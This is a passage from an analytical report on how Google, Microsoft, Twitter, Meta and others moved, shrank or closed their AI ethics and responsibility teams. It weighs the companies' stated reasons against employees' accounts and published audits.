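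The team's work is harder to trace. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the change would bring responsible-AI work into an established trust and safety programme and extend that work across the company. He declined to say how AI Principles reviews would now be done, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Hundreds of other people at Google worked on AI oversight, but this team was the most prominent, and its remit covered all the company's core services.

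A reviewer who compares a proposed project with a set of principles can conclude that the company should not build it at all. Trust and safety staff usually come in after the company has decided to build it. Moving reviewers into the trust and safety office could give the reviewers more power over a project's details but less say over whether it should go ahead.

Later evidence is mixed and comes from Google itself. In its 2026 report, Google says it reviews application launches "systematically", using central expert risk reviews and several specialised forums. If so, reviews may now cover more products than when most teams could skip them. The report's examples are mostly about testing. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, completed over 350 exercises in 2025, with child safety among its main subjects. This work is useful, but readers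 can't tell from that number how many proposals Google rejected for conflicting with its principles.

### Responsible-AI researchers move towards the models

In 2021, Google put researchers from several teams under Marian Croak, in an organisation that became known as Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described the reorganisation as an attempt to stabilise the groups. The organisation was announced with ten teams, but its head of product, Tulsee Doshi, later told Tech Brew that it began with five or six. The accessibility team soon moved to Google's "core" business, and some fairness researchers, including people who worked on image recognition, had never been part of Croak's organisation.

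By January 2023 the group was studying language models and programs that generate images from text. It did applied research as well as what *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023) called foundational and socio-technical research, which studies technology together with its social setting. Three months later Google merged Brain with DeepMind. Google said the new laboratory would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but it kept the responsible AI group in Google Research. For the next year, the group worked in a different division from many of the people building Gemini.

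Pichai ended that separation in April 2024. He told employees in a memo that the responsible-AI teams in Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and that the remaining model-building teams in Research would move there too. Google Research kept computing systems, basic machine learning and applied science, so responsible AI would have fitted poorly there anyway.

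Pichai's second reason was accountability. He argued that putting researchers with the model builders, and other responsibility staff in trust and safety, would make it clear who was responsible at each stage and get problems found in products back to the model teams sooner. He also said Google was standardising the requirements for launching AI features and spending more on adversarial testing.

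A recent failure of Gemini's image generator may have played a part. Google had paused the tool after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, some of which replaced white people with people of other races. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* connects the memo to that episode, although Pichai did not mention it. Such a failure is a good reason to have fairness specialists work closely with the model team. They would want to see the training instructions and early outputs, and they would need someone on the team to listen to them.

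The move gave them a better chance of that access, but it also put them in a laboratory whose main task was to produce competitive models. Pichai's memo presented all its changes as ways to work "better and faster". He did not say who would set the researchers' agenda after the transfer, how much computing time they would get or whether they could object to a launch. He ended by warning all employees not to use the company as a "personal platform" or fight over disruptive issues, although raising such issues is part of an ethics researcher's job.

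### New leadership at DeepMind

The next change began on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up running DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president and now reports to Pichai. He leads Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) gave two reasons for the change. Pichai wanted to speed up Google's work and stay at the frontier, and Hassabis wanted time for the "big picture" of AGI, which he felt was close. Hassabis would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu. On the same day, Pichai announced that Jeff Dean was leaving to start a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Neither message mentioned the responsibility teams.

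Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to its headquarters in California and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The engineers were tired, and some were frustrated that Gemini had fallen behind its rivals, but it is easy to check their point that DeepMind, which used to have a chief executive, now has a senior vice-president of Google in charge.

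The new head also inherited a late model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had missed three release deadlines. A safety team's position inside a laboratory matters more under that kind of pressure, because the team's concerns can delay a release further.

### Ninety people, due to move in September

About three weeks later, Google told DeepMind's AI responsibility team that it was moving to global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the move after reviewing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

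Some of the team's members tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, a core task of AI safety. Others studied how people interact with chatbots and how this affects them psychologically, which is closer to AI ethics. It is unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google Research in 2024, or whether the group included the people who ran the AGI Safety Council. If it did, the council's support staff would now work in a different division from its chair.

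Members of the team had three main objections, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Journal's report. They feared that their research would become less independent and that they would be worse at detecting threats. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know which questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

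The third objection is the most specific and probably the most serious. Suppose developers give Gemini a new way to remember earlier conversations. A researcher who hears about it over lunch can design a study of emotional dependence before the feature launches. If she first sees it in a finished model, she can still run a test, but it may address an outdated concern. A formal agreement to share models would not fully solve this, because it covers only what someone already knows to ask for.

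Google denied that the transfer would affect its safety programmes. In a statement to the Journal, it said that many teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them inform the safety of its models and products. This is a fairly reasonable answer, because global affairs, which included Google's lobbyists, had also contained its compliance office since at least 2022 and its trust and safety staff, including most of Gennai's old team, since at least 2024. If they were still there, the DeepMind team would be joining a large group of people with related jobs.

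The refused requests are harder to interpret. They show that some employees valued access to the research groups enough to try to leave their own team. But Google may have refused to keep the team whole, and a company that wanted to weaken the team could have let the team's best people leave. There is still little public evidence of what has happened to the team's work since September.

### Opposite directions, different reasons

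| Date | Who moved | Where to | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Compliance office in global affairs | More centralised governance |
| Jan 2024 | About 27 of Responsible Innovation's 30 staff | Trust and safety, also in global affairs | To put responsible AI in an established programme and extend it across Google |
| Apr 2024 | Responsible-AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be close to model building |
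| Sep 2026 (planned) | DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams together |

Google said the April 2024 move would bring responsibility researchers closer to the model builders, and the 2026 move would bring a responsibility team closer to other responsibility teams. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict when the model builders are in one division and most of the responsibility staff are in another. Google has not publicly explained why it changed its priority.

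One possible explanation is that the work had changed. By 2026 Google had written procedures for testing its most advanced models, and a team in another building can follow a settled procedure more easily than it can invent one. This would fit the routine parts of chemical and biological testing, but it fits the chatbot studies much less well because researchers are still working out what to measure.

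Independence is a stronger argument for the move, although Google did not make it in its reported statement. Safety testers who report to the head of Gemini could be pressed to reach the conclusions he wants, particularly after three missed deadlines, much as auditors could if they reported to the finance director. Moving the testers out of the laboratory would free them from his priorities, but they would then report to a division that deals with governments and has its own reasons to prefer good news. The staff expected to lose independence, and their judgement deserves some weight because they knew both sets of managers better than outsiders do. They were not neutral, however, since they were being moved against their will.

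A simpler explanation, given the wider reorganisation, is that Google moved the responsibility team because it was integrating DeepMind into the rest of the company. The team's 2024 move was also part of a larger consolidation. In both years, Google rearranged its model-building business and moved responsibility staff in the same memo or within a few weeks. This doesn't prove that the teams' own needs came second, but it would explain why Google gave opposite reasons two years apart, apparently without noticing a conflict.

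As of February 2026, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approved model releases, and Google has not announced that the forum is moving. After the transfer, people in global affairs would test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a body in DeepMind would decide whether to release it. Separating the two may do little harm if the testers have a seat on the forum and see models early, but if they only send it a report late in the process, Google will have undone most of what Pichai said he wanted in 2024.

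## Why did Microsoft close its ethics and society team but keep its Office of Responsible AI?

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and a committee called Aether, which advises on new problems. Microsoft said it was spreading the team's expertise through its product groups, while members of the team blamed the rush to ship OpenAI's models. Good evidence supports both explanations, and differences in who the team and the office reported to may explain why Microsoft kept only the office.

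### Advice, rules and design

Aether came first. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016 to bring together experts in AI, ethics, law and policy, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, meaning those likely to injure someone, damage their legal position or life opportunities, or restrict their human rights. Projects that met any criterion went to a special review. Some reviews led Microsoft to refuse or limit work for particular customers.

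In 2019 Aether helped to set up the Office of Responsible AI, now led by Aether's former chief counsel, Natasha Crampton, and handed it the sensitive-use reviews. Microsoft lists the office's other functions as setting company-wide rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, and helping to shape new laws. Its rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft first wrote in 2019 and published in revised form in 2022. Aether now mainly advises, but it also organises studies of unreleased technology, including one of GPT-4 that gave the product team guidance months before the general release.

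Mira Lane led the ethics and society team within an engineering division, Cloud+AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Mira Lane*. The team employed designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists, according to Microsoft's *Responsible innovation the next wave of design thinking*. Its methods included Judgment Call, a game in which players write product reviews to imagine how a technology could affect different people. The game is part of Microsoft's public toolkit, *Responsible innovation*.

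The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), which drew on a case study of Microsoft, called the problem the ethics and society team worked on the "intention-action gap". In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member said product staff would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how they applied. The former member said the team showed them how, and also had to "create rules in areas where there were none".

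### Bing Image Creator and the artists

In 2022 Microsoft was preparing Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn a written request into a picture. Testing showed that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, the ethics and society team warned that this could harm artists and, through their complaints, Microsoft's brand. The team also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

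The team suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. It also proposed a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name.

A reviewer who applied only the sensitive-use criteria could easily have missed this problem. An artist who loses commissions to imitations has not obviously suffered an injury or lost a legal right, although someone could argue that their "life opportunities" have shrunk. Aether might have spotted the general danger in a study of image models, but an advisory committee would not normally design a marketplace. The ethics and society team studied how one product behaved, identified a harm that the rules did not clearly cover and proposed changes that the product's designers could make.

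The office's rules also covered individual products, so the division of labour was not strict in practice. Microsoft (2022) described how the revised Standard controlled how customers could use Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates lifelike synthetic voices.

Having a design team also did not guarantee that anyone would follow its advice. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched Image Creator in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it is not clear what those were.

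### From about 30 people to none

The ethics and society team peaked at roughly 30 people in 2020. In October 2022, the month Image Creator launched, Microsoft cut it to about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president of AI, then met the staff, and Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. He told them that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on managers to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would move to other parts of the company because of that pressure.

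One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. He said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", with more of the work happening in product teams and less in the central hub.

The remaining members joined daily meetings with the staff building Bing's chatbot, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In December Montgomery emailed them that their work was still vital and that more teams would need their help. After the chatbot launched in February 2023, they recorded their remaining worries that users might depend on it too much, believe its mistakes or take it for a person. On 6 March Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating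 the team.

Most of the figures are reliable. Crampton confirmed the final count of seven in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). The Times dates the layoff to mid-March, but Platformer gives both the day and the hour of the call, so 6 March is probably right. Only Platformer reports the figure of 30. The difference of 23 isn't necessarily the number of people Microsoft transferred in October, because some may have left between 2020 and then. The team's size just before those transfers is not public.

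Four people familiar with the team told the Times that most of its 30 members went to other groups. The seven who lost their jobs were among 10,000 people laid off across Microsoft that winter, when Twitter and Meta were also cutting staff.

### Why the office survived

Crampton explained the closure by arguing that no single team or discipline could have made the whole company responsible. Microsoft had copied the way it handled privacy, security and accessibility, giving each main business group a senior leader for responsible AI and a network of trained "champions". It had also moved members of the ethics and society team into user-research and design teams, and invested in the group that runs Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. By her account, closing the team completed a plan to embed its staff in other teams.

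The plan makes sense for a company with more than 145,000 employees, where 30 people could not sit in on the design of every product. But the company-wide layoffs better explain why Microsoft cut the last seven people. If it wanted to spread the team's expertise, it could have transferred them too, particularly as their manager had written three months earlier that more teams would need them.

The employees' account is strongest on the October cut, because Montgomery himself named speed as the reason in a private meeting, where a gentler explanation would have been easier to give. Sam Schillace, a technology executive, took a similar view. In March 2023 he wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things Microsoft could fix later, Communications Today reported. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft could have spread out the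 team because it preferred embedded staff and chosen the moment because it was in a hurry.

Neither account directly explains why Microsoft kept the office, but the two units' reporting lines and work suggest a reason. Crampton reported to Smith, the president, while the ethics and society team belonged to the engineering side of the company, where Montgomery was under orders to ship. The office also did work that Microsoft would have had to replace, such as reviewing sensitive contracts and preparing for new laws, whereas products could still launch without the team's design advice. This is an inference, as no executive is on record comparing the two units. Scott's role complicates this explanation, because he co-chaired the council that oversees responsible AI at Microsoft and was also one of the two people Montgomery said the pressure came from.

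Five current and former employees told the Times that they had not seen the Office of Responsible AI's guidelines consistently enforced or followed. Three people said that ethics specialists working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used, despite Microsoft's principle of transparency. Crampton replied that key people had access to the training data and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

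### What the staffing counts can show

Microsoft's main answer to its critics was that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown. In May 2023 Crampton put the number at nearly 350, of whom 129 worked on responsible AI full time and the rest had it as a core part of another job. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the total had passed 400 by the end of 2023, up 16.6% in six months, and more than half worked on it full time.

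These figures imply that full-time staff grew by more than the total did. An increase of 16.6% on 350 gives about 408 people. If more than half of them were full time, there were at least 205 full-time staff, 76 more than in May. The total rose by only about 58, so the number of part-timers must have fallen, probably because some of them went full time. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that the new members included existing employees as well as new hires. Microsoft had clearly committed more working time to the subject, but it had not necessarily recruited 58 people.

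The count covers researchers, engineers, policy staff and salespeople. It includes people on the AI Red Team, who attack Microsoft's systems to find security flaws and problems such as stereotyping. Part of the growth came from the champions, employees whom senior leaders chose to advise their colleagues on the rules. Microsoft had more than 140 champions, over 50 of whom had joined the programme in 2023.

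*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on safe AI. It assumed that 400 full-time and part-time people were equivalent to 300 full-time ones, and divided that by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at the company. The assumption is reasonable, but the estimate of AI employees was a year old, and there is no agreement on what share would be enough.

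Later reports make the comparison harder. The governance chapters of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which came out on 1 September, describe who does what but give no staff total. The reports focus more on how much work the staff do. The red team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled over 450 sensitive-use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about 48 such reviews a week.

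These numbers can't settle the argument about the ethics and society team. Microsoft's first detailed count dates from after the closure, so it can't show what the company lost. More importantly, the employees complained about losing one kind of work. If a company hired 60 security testers and dismissed 30 design advisers, its responsible-AI staff would grow by 30 while nobody advised the designers. The review totals, like Google's, don't show how many launches a reviewer delayed or stopped. It would be more useful to know what the transferred members did in their new jobs and whether their managers let them continue the old work.

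### Policy and testing in 2026

The Office of Responsible AI still leads on policy. It decides which new rules to write and consults researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate engineering team builds the tools that product groups need to follow the rules. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard for 2026. A council chaired by Smith and Scott meets every quarter, and a corporate vice-president in each part of the business is accountable for applying the rules there.

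The rules now cover AI safety as well as AI ethics. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025, deals with models that could help people threaten national security. The company has since updated it to address loss of control. The new Standard includes these requirements alongside those for ordinary products.

Product teams assess the models first, and the AI Red Team, which works independently of them, tests the riskiest systems. Over the past year Microsoft also used ten outside firms for general testing, and eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons.

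Microsoft AI, the division behind the company's own MAI models and Copilot Health, does much of its own testing under this arrangement. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025, the developers tested it without safeguards, then with filters, and then against hostile prompts and a public benchmark. A final child safety check showed that the model sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter, even though it would block some harmless pictures. The division later built its own testing platform, which it used for MAI-Image-2 alongside the company's central tests.

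The office helps review sensitive products. It worked with the division's health team to review Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. The first release, in May 2026, was limited to selected adults in the United States. These case studies come from Microsoft itself, and all of them end in a launch. They are decent evidence that safety work changes products, but they don't show whether the office could stop one if it wanted to.

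The old team worried that people would grow dependent on a chatbot or mistake it for a person. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy, new in the 2026 report, now requires measures against humanlike behaviour and emotional entanglement. The team also worried about the imitation of living artists, but the published safety assessment of MAI-Image-2, a model now offered in Bing Image Creator, does not mention it. The main risks that the model's developers identified were violence, nudity and child safety. Copyright lawyers or other staff may be dealing with the imitation of artists.

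## How did Twitter, Meta and other companies close or disperse their teams?

Microsoft kept its rule-writing office when it laid off the last of its ethics and society team. Twitter, by contrast, dismissed all but one member of its machine-learning ethics team in early November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk took over the company, according to Business Insider. Meta broke up one team in September 2022 and another in November 2023, but said that most of the staff would move to other jobs in the company.

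### What Twitter's audits found

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's ethics team. VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* describes the team as working to make the company's algorithms fairer and more transparent. Two audits that Twitter published in 2021 are examples of this kind of work.

In September 2020, users complained that Twitter's cropping tool, which chose the part of a photo to show in a preview, seemed to favour light-skinned faces. The tool scored points across the photo for saliency (how likely people were to look there) and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. One user had tried 92 comparisons, too few to settle the matter. For *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran 10,000 comparisons for each pairing of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each time, they placed two celebrities' photos side by side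 and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point.

Twitter's tool strongly favoured women over men and, to a lesser degree, white people over Black people. An even-handed tool would have picked each group about half the time, but Twitter's picked white women over Black men in 63.5% of comparisons. It therefore picked the Black man only 57% as often as the white woman (36.5 / 63.5), which would fail both the 80% and 85% pass marks that engineers asked about in Ali and colleagues' interviews.

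The cause was less clear, because the preference for white men over Black men reversed when Yee and colleagues scored the photos separately and then compared the scores. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, so light skin may have stood out more when the tool processed both pictures together. Yee and colleagues also tested a complaint that the tool cropped to women's bodies. In 100 photos of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the tool cropped to something like the number on a sports shirt.

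Yee and colleagues nevertheless advised Twitter to drop saliency-based cropping. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49, the tool always shows everyone the first, so a trivial difference in score completely excludes the second. Even a tool with equal rates would take the choice away from the person who posted the photo. A Financial Times article, reproduced in Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, credits the team with fixing the bias.

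The other audit examined which politicians gained from Twitter's ranking algorithm. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left 1% of its users on a chronological feed, and by 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared how many people in this group and how many users with the ranked feed saw tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries.

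In Canada, the Conservatives' tweets reached 167% more people on ranked feeds than in a group of the same size on chronological feeds, and the Liberals' tweets reached 43% more. The main right-wing party gained more from ranking in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

This was an awkward finding for Twitter to publish about its main product, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the algorithm to help the right. Huszár and colleagues found no link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. The researchers could not identify what caused the difference between parties. They also warned that people in the control group saw posts that other users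 had found through ranking, so the true effect was probably larger.

### Who continued the audits?

The ethics team expected to close. One former member told Wired that they knew "the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed", according to Business Insider. Three weeks before the takeover, the team published a paper on bias in content moderation through an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. Members said they hurried out several more on misinformation and algorithms. On the eve of the layoffs, Chowdhury posted a picture that seemed to show she was locked out of her work email, and about half a dozen colleagues soon wrote that they had lost their jobs too, Gizmodo reported.

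Researchers outside Twitter studied political amplification. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's algorithm amplified Musk's own account far more than any other in the study. Platformer had alleged that Twitter used special code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The finding is consistent with the allegation but can't prove that the code existed. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), researchers created 120 artificial accounts and collected more than nine million tweets during six weeks around the 2024 US election.

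*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the feed changed users' opinions as well as what they saw. The study randomly assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, by which time Twitter had become X, and had complete results for 4,965 people. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of the people assigned to the algorithm came to regard the criminal investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to.

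Outsiders have therefore answered a question that the 2021 audit did not cover. But they had to pay volunteers and rely on X to offer a chronological feed, and they had no access to a control group of two million. Unlike Yee and colleagues, who audited the cropping tool, they also had no coworkers at the company who could act on their advice. It is unclear whether anyone at X has repeated either audit.

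### "Everyone's job" at Twitch and xAI

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, closed its AI ethics team during layoffs in the spring of 2023. Women and people of colour had long complained about harassment there, and critics said the algorithms that recommended streamers made it worse. Twitch had set up the team to examine those algorithms, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Nelson's *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)* (2023). The layoffs also removed about 15% of the staff who monitored abuse, former employees told Bloomberg Law (*Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers*, 2023).

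A person familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Twitch had made every team working on AI products accountable for bias instead. Twitch declined to comment. The arrangement can work if each team has someone with the time and skill to check for bias, but it is not known whether Twitch's teams did.

Musk gave a similar answer about xAI, the AI company that now owns X. In February 2026 he replied that safety was everyone's job there, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange, and its news page is a weak source. Musk was responding to two former employees who had spoken anonymously to The Verge. One called safety "a dead org at xAI", according to TechCrunch's *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, which also reported that at least one of the two had left before that month's wave of departures. The other said that Musk regarded safety measures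 as censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported that Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution".

Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left the same week. In his farewell post he thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). His exit is therefore poor evidence of a quarrel over safety. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

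People used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make more than a million sexualised images, including some of real women and minors. This is strong evidence that xAI's safeguards were bad, but without a headcount, nobody outside the company can tell whether it closed a safety team or never had much of one.

### Meta's general practitioners

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, set up Meta's Responsible Innovation team in 2018. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a general practitioner who sees the whole patient early and refers them to specialists. In office hours or longer workshops, the staff helped product teams look for possible harms under ten headings, from privacy and safety to economic security. During the pandemic, the team wrote guidance on questions such as whether profiteers could exploit a new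 Covid-19 tool.

Other teams reviewed products for privacy and safety before launch. The Responsible Innovation team gave advice, and Stewart did not mention any power to stop anything. But Zvika Krieger, who used to lead the team, said it had contributed to the decision not to let users of Facebook's dating service filter people by race.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, fifteen months after Stewart published her account of why she was optimistic about it. According to Sinclair's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, the company said it remained committed to the team's goals but preferred separate teams for specific issues. It expected most members to find other roles in the company but did not guarantee anyone a new role.

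Meta's reason is plausible for harms that a specialist team already covers, since a privacy team will probably know more about privacy than a generalist does. But a race filter on a dating service does not clearly belong to the teams that handle privacy, misinformation or hate speech. Stewart had created the central team for such cases, and Meta did not say who would now look for them.

### Responsible AI joins the generative-AI group

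Meta had a second team, Responsible AI, which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Civil rights specialists helped the team with technical, policy and legal assessments, according to Meta's *Responsible AI*. In June 2022 Meta moved the team into its Social Impact team and handed most of the central AI organisation's systems to product groups. Meta (2022) explained that the central organisation had found it hard to work closely enough with the products.

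Meta laid off some members of its Responsible AI team in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. That autumn, in its response to the British government's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", but within weeks it had split up the remaining members.

Most members of Meta's Responsible AI team went to the generative-AI group, which built products such as chatbots and image generators, and the others went to AI infrastructure. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the change would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* reported that he also told The Information that Meta would keep investing in safe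 and responsible AI, and that the former members would still support such work across the company.

Like Google's transfer of its responsible-AI researchers in 2024, the move had the advantage of putting specialists near the people who build the models, but it also placed them under managers with products to ship. According to Carvill, they kept some shared work, but he did not say who would choose it. It is unclear how large the team was at the time or how much fairness work its members continued to do.

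The generative-AI group they joined in 2023 did not last long either. In May 2025 Meta divided its AI work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). It launched Meta Superintelligence Labs in June and later dissolved AGI Foundations. According to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. Staff who stayed throughout have probably changed managers several times.

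### A questionnaire in place of a reviewer

Meta also had other people who checked products before launch, and in 2025 it began to change their work. That May, NPR obtained internal documents showing that AI systems would soon carry out up to 90% of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. Meta planned an exception for the European Union, where the law is stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

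Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle new or complex issues. But WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman of Meta also disputed the report, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and that people remained in control, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*.

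The two sides may partly describe the same system. If people write the rules and software applies them to a product team's questionnaire answers, Sherman can say that people made the decision, even though the team got an instant decision without speaking to a reviewer. This may well be an improvement for small changes to familiar features, since it would free reviewers for harder cases. The danger is that Meta could misjudge which cases are hard, because a questionnaire covers only the harms that the people who wrote it thought of, and product staff are unlikely to report a problem they have never considered. Responsible Innovation's workshops were meant to find those problems.

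In June 2026, Meta recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three co-founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, along with some of its staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that they would work on the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The hires add to Meta's AI safety expertise but do little to replace the ethics advice it lost.

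### Money, Musk or generative AI?

Generative AI is unlikely to explain why Twitter closed its ethics team or why Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, because both closures came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is a much more likely explanation for the end of Meta's Responsible AI team, since Meta moved most of that team to its generative-AI group while investing heavily to compete with OpenAI and Google.

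Twitter's ethics team seems to have closed because Elon Musk bought the company. The team expected him to close it and rushed to publish its work before he did. But Musk also dismissed about half of Twitter's staff within days of taking over, so it is hard to tell how much the closure reflected his opinion of ethics research and how much his wish for a much smaller company.

Krieger's explanation for the closure of Responsible Innovation is more convincing than the usual one, cost-cutting. He told Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*, that such teams face "a higher bar" for showing their impact when money is tight. Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, he said, because nobody wants to use a platform full of toxic speech. A team that prevents harms before launch has less to show because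 those harms never happen. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, placed the closure among Meta's cost cuts after its first fall in revenue as a public company, but Meta would save little by closing a team of two dozen and keeping most of them.

Krieger also said that the team had had particular support from Michael Schroepfer, Meta's chief technology officer, who had announced his departure the year before. Losing a senior ally would have made the higher bar harder to meet. Hemant Taneja, an investor who chaired a group promoting responsible innovation, blamed Meta's earlier approach. He thought that the company had started such work only in reaction to its problems and had never built it into the business.

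### Were ethics staff cut more than others?

Public figures don't show whether companies laid off ethics staff at a higher rate than comparable staff. Working that out would require knowing how many people in each group each company employed before the layoffs and how many lost their jobs. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* reports that the Financial Times put the number of ethics staff affected in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of technology workers laid off. That difference shows only that the companies had few ethics staff to begin with.

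Twitter cut nearly its whole ethics team while keeping about half the company, but this is little evidence that it singled out ethics. If managers had tossed a coin for each employee, a team of 16, say, would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of keeping at most one member. However, companies often cut whole teams at once, and if Twitter had tossed one coin per team, the ethics team would have had an even chance of closing.

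Meta's figures also don't show whether ethics staff were more likely to lose their jobs. In November 2022 the company laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its workforce. At that rate, about three of the two dozen people in Responsible Innovation would have lost their jobs, but Meta has not said how many failed to find another post. The same layoffs eliminated Probability, a 50-person research team that worked on statistical modelling, recommendations and chip design. Its work was unrelated to ethics and its closure drew far less attention, so a list of closures compiled from news reports will tend to make ethics teams look unusually vulnerable.

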